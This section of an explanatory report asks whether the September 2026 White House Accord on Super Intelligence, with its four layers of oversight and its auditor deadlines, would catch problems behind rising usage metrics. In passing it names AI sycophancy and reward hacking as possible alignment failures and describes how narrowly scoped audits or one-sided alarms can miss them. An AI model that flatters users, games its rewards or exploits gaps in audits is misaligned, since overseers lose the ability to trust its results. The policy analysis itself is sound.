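### Would the White House Accord cover these metrics?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Trump called it morally binding.

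The companies committed to four layers of oversight, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and keep models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
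- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

None of the four layers mentions usage, user ratings or completed tasks, so an auditor has no duty to ask why approval rose or who caused a surge in traffic. The wording allows such questions, since "areas like" is open-ended and a company could reasonably count sycophancy or reward hacking as alignment failures. But the company would have to choose to do so. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, criticises the Accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

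Another difficulty is that the auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended". Washington State accurately defended its fraud software in nearly the same words, although the software finished a day too late. An auditor who tests only for this could also pass a one-sided alarm that ignores a tripling of sign-ups, because the alarm is designed to ignore increases.

In early December the companies agreed on deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each is to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will also aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing,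 so some committees may meet before they have any findings.

The Accord also does not define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that an evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for a broader endorsement. She runs a firm that sells this kind of audit, so stricter standards would probably bring it business, but the Accord's wording supports her concern.

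The January standards are the obvious place to fix this. A company could require its staff to record the cause of every large rise in a headline metric and to review a random sample of completed tasks each quarter. The external auditor would then have to test both controls.
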